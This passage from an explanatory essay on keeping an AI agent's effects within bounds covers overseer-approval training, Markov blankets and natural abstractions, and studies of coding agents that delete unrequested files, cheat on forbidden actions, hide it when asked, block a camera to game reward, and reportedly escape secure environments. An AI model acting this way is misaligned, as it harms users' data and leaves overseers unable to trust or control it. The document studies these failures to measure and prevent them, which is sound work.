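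The last setting was a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode was supposed to end when the camera detected the first one going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view and pushed in both boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one. When the overseer's estimates were noisy, an agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all.

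The protection requires the overseer to approve actions based on whether they seem good in advance. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results, by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and rewarding the summary accordingly. The model went back to using nationality. Judging actions in advance also limits what the agent can learn, because it may never find an excellent move that the overseer would have mistaken for a bad one. Farquhar and colleagues did not think the protection was worth this limitation for the systems of early 2025, and proposed MONA for much stronger ones.

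In the tank example, MONA would remove the reward for gaining access to the neighbours' valve in order to use it later, unless the overseer approved of the idea. The agent could still affect the neighbours in several ways. A single large step, such as starting a program, can carry out a whole plan, so each step must be too small to do unacceptable damage. The agent still gains by making an action look good to the overseer. It may also have acquired other aims before this training began. Finally, an overseer who doesn't know that drawing water at full rate shuts off the neighbours' boiler will approve of doing so, and the boiler will shut off even though nobody intended it.

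### Summaries that travel

Each of these designs needs somebody to draw a border. One way to draw it is with a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables B that separates an inside X from an outside Y. Once B is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside:

$$P(Y \mid X, B) = P(Y \mid B)$$

*The Telephone Theorem* gives the example of a box that someone closes and later opens. The box's blanket is its walls, together with its state at closing and at opening. For the workshop between eleven and noon, the blanket is whatever crosses the walls, pipes and wires during that hour, plus the state of the room at the start and the end. This blanket only identifies where influence has to cross and doesn't block any of it, so all the seized water would still pass through. It removes neither the controller's incentive to act across the border nor the effects of doing so.

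The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the stronger claim that what matters far away is usually a short summary of what happens locally. *The Telephone Theorem* describes a series of nested blankets, each passing a message to the next, as in the children's game. Over a long distance, the only information that survives is what every blanket passes on perfectly. Suppose the message is a single 0 or 1 and each blanket flips it with probability 10%. After 20 blankets, it is right 50.6% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But a quantity that nothing along the way can change, such as the total volume of water in a sealed system, arrives intact.

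*Abstractions as Redundant Information* applies the same idea to a gear. Once you know the gear's overall rotation, the small vibrations of two distant parts are independent of each other. The rotation is the summary, and you could measure it from almost any part of the gear.

If this holds for the workshop, the neighbours' lives depend on a few quantities, such as the flow from the mains, the noise and the load on the power line, and hardly at all on where each molecule in the tank is. An author could require those few to stay within their usual ranges instead of listing everything in the street. There is some reason to think the choice of quantities isn't arbitrary. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing that one agent can translate such a summary into another agent's terms. Roughly, the summary must account for everything the parts have in common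 and be recoverable from different parts separately. This would help with Fodor's fridgeons by giving a reason, independent of anyone's taste, to prefer some variables over others.

*The Telephone Theorem* gives more reason to call the summaries natural than the borders. It applies to any suitable series of nested blankets, so it gives no reason to choose the workshop's wall over the edge of the property. The theorem also doesn't show that the summaries are short. Wentworth offers that as an empirical observation, and argues that something like it must often be true for science to work as it does.

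A strong optimizer can make the observation false. If each layer receives 15 copies of the message, takes the majority value and passes on 15 new copies, the message is still correct more than 99.9% of the time after 20 layers. The theorem still holds, but the summary now includes a detail that noise would otherwise have erased. People preserve such details whenever they send a letter, and its exact wording can change what happens a thousand miles away. A list of flow, noise and electrical load may be complete enough for a thermostat. If a controller can write to the water company, the list must also include the contents of its messages. If it can build new equipment, it may make more entries necessary after the author has finished the list.

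An optimizer also has no general reason to keep the summary at its usual values. It can affect distant things only by changing the part of its surroundings that has effects far away. Plan B, for example, works by changing the flow and pressure in the neighbours' pipe, which are among the first quantities an author would list. Knowing the summary tells the author what to measure, but the controller still needs some other reason not to change those quantities.

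## Testing whether the effects stayed inside

An author who has written a bounded goal can also give it to a system and, once the system finishes, measure what changed outside the region. Most evidence of this kind comes from *coding agents*, language models that edit files and run commands to carry out a request. People give them bounded tasks every day, such as deleting one old branch or fixing one function, and a computer can record most of what the agents do.

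### Comparing the state before and after

The test needs a record of the state before the run, another record afterwards, and a list of permitted changes, which does the job of a frame condition. If $s_0(x)$ and $s_1(x)$ are the values of variable x before and after, and P is the set of variables the agent may change, the outside effects are

$$\{\,x : s_1(x) \neq s_0(x)\,\} \setminus P$$

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to files. In one example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when running the Sonnet 4.6 model. A test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have counted this as a success.

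Reports of real accidents help testers decide what to record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe actual harm and 49 describe a demonstrated attack. In 42% of those 207 cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, so recording only the project directory would have missed it. In 17%, the agent leaked a secret. Reading a password doesn't change any files, so Qu and colleagues also log the agent's actions and count reading certain sensitive files as an overstep.

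The timing of the check matters too. Among the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues that include when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% had not noticed at all. Somebody eventually made these cases public, so the true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher. Suppose an agent leaves a scheduled job that deletes old files every Sunday. A record of the system taken on Friday shows one new schedule entry and no missing files. To catch the deletions, the tester has to keep the system running past Sunday and check again, as was done with the grids when scoring SafeLife.

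The longer the tester waits, though, the more changes come from causes other than the agent. On a live system, the tester would therefore need to compare the result with a copy of the system in which the agent never acted.

Checking only the agent's commands can miss changes to the state. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which the agent ran exactly the command the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file with a comment, and in the other, a database update also dropped three tables. Neither side effect was visible in the command, but comparing the states showed the source file's new contents and a database that had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

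An agent that does nothing passes any test of outside effects, so testers have to score task completion separately. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. It also shows that which changes are permitted is partly a matter of opinion. The benchmark's designers marked 13 tasks as too ambiguous to carry out without asking the user first, but annotators agreed about only 10 of them.

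### Stating the scope

Qu and colleagues built 500 small scenarios, each with a harmless request and some *traps*, meaning out-of-scope actions that a program can detect. They kept a scenario only if the agent could finish the task without setting off any trap and a scripted cautious run set off fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. They ran about 7,500 trials with six models in four agent *frameworks*, the programs that carry out a model's commands and decide when to ask the user for permission.

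Each scenario in a separate set of 76 had two versions of the request, identical except that one included a paragraph on what the agent was allowed to touch. The table shows how often Claude Code overstepped.

| Model | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With GLM-4.6, the number of scenarios with oversteps rose from 0 to 13 of the 76. The effect of stating the scope is much less certain than the table suggests, however, because the researchers picked these scenarios by hand. In the set of 500, which also varied the style of the request and the number of files, the same agent overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limits and 11.8% with explicit ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the researchers repeated part of the paired test, MiniMax's rate was 6.6% instead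 of 21.1%. Stating the scope probably helps, but it can't be relied on to eliminate oversteps.

Qu and colleagues were more interested in how the paragraph affects a test. An agent that has read a list of limits can check its actions against it without working out what the user would mind. For most real goals, such a list leaves out nearly everything that matters to the user, and a perfect score gives little information about how the agent handles what was left out.

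*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording more finely. It covered 69 kinds of task from software operations, many modelled on real accidents, with 32 wordings of each, for 2,208 prompts. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action and identify its target, and in whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. For each task, the researchers listed by hand what should change and what must not. They tested five combinations of framework and model, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, with all permission requests switched off.

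The target mattered most. These results are for runs in which the agent acted, and a run can count in both of the last two rows.

| | Target named exactly | Target described most vaguely |
|---|---|---|
| Right change and nothing else | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Changed a wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Went beyond the scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Stating the action vaguely had a smaller effect, lowering the share of entirely correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

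Even when the target was named exactly, nearly a third of the actions went beyond the scope, partly because of what the agent had to change. On tasks that change a single object, such as a branch or a build folder, agents went beyond the scope in 14% to 38% of all runs. On tasks that work through shared settings, such as traffic routing or storage limits, they did so in 60% to 77%. The same difference would arise if the workshop controller could fill the tank either by opening its own inlet or by raising the pressure for the whole street. The goal for the second method could be stated as precisely as the goal for the first, and pursuing it could still affect every neighbour.

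### Tasks that succeed and still do harm

Ji and colleagues' agents often stopped without doing anything. For *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead looked for tasks that agents complete correctly while damaging something else. They started with 200 programming tasks that already had tests for correctness. A language model then made small, innocent-looking changes to the instructions until a fairly weak agent passed the correctness test and caused a particular harm that a second test could detect. This produced 1,046 cases, and they kept the 150 that other models rated highest for quality.

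In one of these, the user wants to add the contents of one file to the end of another, and mentions that running the script twice should not add them twice. The agent adds the contents and then empties the source file. A second run therefore adds nothing, which satisfies the request as worded, but the user has lost the source file.

Four stronger models, none of them used to build the benchmark, attempted the 150 tasks. On average they completed 95.1% of the tasks correctly, 58.2% while also causing the harm and only 37.0% without causing it. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already done harm, so these are not rates for everyday work. Reviewers who checked 25 of the tasks also rejected 16% of those, for example because the supposed harm was something the user might reasonably have wanted. Still, the result shows that passing the task's own test is very weak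 evidence of staying inside the region.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assembled about 7,400 more ordinary requests based on 115 real software projects and used them to test four frameworks with models from 2025. When asked for the missing body of a function, GPT-5 in the OpenHands framework also changed the function's accompanying description in 59.3% of cases. When asked only to run or test a function, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed existing files in 30.0% of cases and the surrounding system in 53.0%, for instance by installing packages.

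In Qu and colleagues' study, Claude Code left behind files nobody had requested in 79.0% of the tasks about running or testing a function, but many of these were test scripts, which plenty of programmers wouldn't mind. A rate of outside effects depends as much on the list of permitted changes as on the agent, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Qu and colleagues checked their list by having people review 50 runs. The reviewers agreed with 19 of the 25 oversteps that their program had flagged and found none that it had missed.

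### Why agents overstep

An agent may overstep its limits because it misreads the request, is careless, has imprecise tools, or finds that overstepping helps it finish. The cause matters to whoever writes the request, because better wording fixes misreading but doesn't stop an optimizer that understands the limits and gains by crossing them.

Ji and colleagues' results are good evidence that agents misread requests. An agent that can't tell which of several old branches the user means will often delete the wrong one, and naming the branch prevents most of these mistakes. Agents may also take the request itself as a sign that something needs changing. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites an experiment in which people repeatedly asked agents to improve code that was already clean, and every model kept editing for several turns. But unclear wording doesn't explain every case. Among the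 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found 38 in which the agent ignored a clear instruction, and 28 in which the session had grown so long that the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from.

Carelessness would explain why the agents in Ji and colleagues' test paid so little attention to how much damage a mistake could do. An experiment by Zhong and colleagues also suggests carelessness. They built a file system that shows an agent what each command has changed and lets the agent undo it, then set 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect. In 8 of them, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. An agent that wanted the damage would have had no reason to undo it, so in these cases the agent had not known the command would cause it. In the other 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the job.

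The tools also make a large difference. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. In Qu and colleagues' test, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios when run in Claude Code and 1.1% when run in OpenHands, which in their set-up asked before continuing. OpenHands still completed slightly more tasks than the other frameworks.

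Do and colleagues compared two remedies directly. Adding rules to the prompt, such as to inspect the relevant files first, barely changed the average rate of misbehaviour. Giving the agents narrower tools, including one that can edit only a single function, lowered it from 12.8% to 10.5% in one framework and from 18.2% to 15.8% in another. That average also includes syntax errors and failed tasks, however. The share of runs that altered existing files without being asked is closer to the present question, and there the picture is mixed:

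| | No remedy | Rules in the prompt | Narrower tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| OpenHands | 15.2% | 10.7% | 11.8% |

The narrow tools probably helped less in OpenHands because its agents could still use the general file editor and the command line. Narrow tools confine an agent only if the more general ones are removed. Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in 77 reports, where a rule covered the agent's built-in tools but not the command line, so an agent forbidden to open a file with a built-in tool could still print it from the command line.

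The remaining explanation is pursuit of the goal itself, which Plan B illustrates. The clearest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested models on cybersecurity tasks and counted an action as cheating if it served the task's goal but was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model cheated or tried to in some runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit it when asked afterwards. Misreading can't explain an action that the instructions expressly forbid, although a model might still have lost track of the instruction.

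The emptied file is harder to classify. The agent gained something by emptying it, because that helped meet the user's second requirement, but the agent may also never have considered that the user might want the file.

A tester could separate these explanations by varying how much an overstep helps. Qu and colleagues made sure that an agent could always finish without overstepping, so their scenarios are more like the vase with a free path around it than like Plan B. For the tank, a tester could install pumps that work 99%, 90% and 50% of the time and count how often the controller takes the neighbours' water. If the count rises as the ordinary plan gets worse, the controller is probably taking the water for the tank's sake. Carelessness alone would give roughly the same count each time, unless harder tasks also make the controller more careless. The studies of coding agents varied the wording,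 the surroundings and the tools, but not how much an overstep helps.

### Stronger and newer models

These results don't suggest that stronger models consistently overstep more, or less, than weaker ones. On Chen and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 did harm in 56.2% of tasks, compared with 72.0% for the older Opus 4.8. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol (50.7%) and GPT-5.5 Pro (53.7%) is small enough to be due to chance. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on nine older safety tests and found that safety did not simply follow capability. On *SABER*'s own 716 tasks, even the best model did something harmful in more than 54%, though some of those tasks contained instructions planted by an attacker.

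The answer can also depend on whether one counts oversteps as a share of all runs or only of those in which the agent acted. In Ji and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-v4 made exactly the right change more often than any other model, in 36.8% of all runs, and also overstepped most often, in 46.3%. Both figures are high because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked a question. About 56% of the runs in which it acted were oversteps, as low a share as for any combination in the study. So an agent that is more willing to act can cause more outside effects in total without being any worse per action. The total matters when deciding whether to let such an agent work unattended.

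None of the studies that compare states covers the strongest models of late 2026. The closest is a test of cheating in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 and which covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats. In one scenario, the agent must free space in storage shared by several teams, and one agent did so by deleting a file that another team was still using.

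According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models released within a few months of each other can differ this much, which suggests that training matters at least as much as capability. The scores also count tampering with the grading program, so they don't measure outside effects alone. A low score is still encouraging, because an agent that rarely cheats has passed up many chances to act outside its region to finish a task.

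### What a clean result leaves open

Comparing states reveals only changes to what somebody recorded. Chen and colleagues check the final state for one particular harm per task, so they miss other damage and anything the agent changed and then put back. Qu and colleagues point out that their logs would miss a change an agent made on a remote service. Their method also needs the limits written down before the run, which brings back the problem of listing everything that should stay the same. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports revelations in 2026 that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure internal environments and broken into other companies' systems.

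Rare effects need a great many runs. If an agent oversteps with probability r each time, the chance of seeing no overstep in n runs is

$$(1-r)^n$$

With r = 0.6% and n = 500 this is about 5%, so 500 clean runs are just enough to make a rate above 0.6% unlikely. A controller with that rate that fills the tank every noon would still cut off the neighbours about twice a year. The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble the real ones.

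Test results won't hold if the optimizer gets stronger after testing. At a strength of k = 100, the Boltzmann optimizer from the tank example seizes the neighbours' supply so rarely that a hundred test runs would have about a 76% chance of showing no seizures. At k = 1,000, it seizes the supply in nearly every run. Testing at several strengths would reveal the trend, but only if the weaker versions could already find the plan.

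A clean result is even weaker evidence when the test was used to choose the system. As with plans screened by an incomplete forecast, the version that passes may be one that disturbs the neighbours in a way the recorder can't detect. The same thing can happen in training that rewards clean test results, without anyone looking at the discarded versions.
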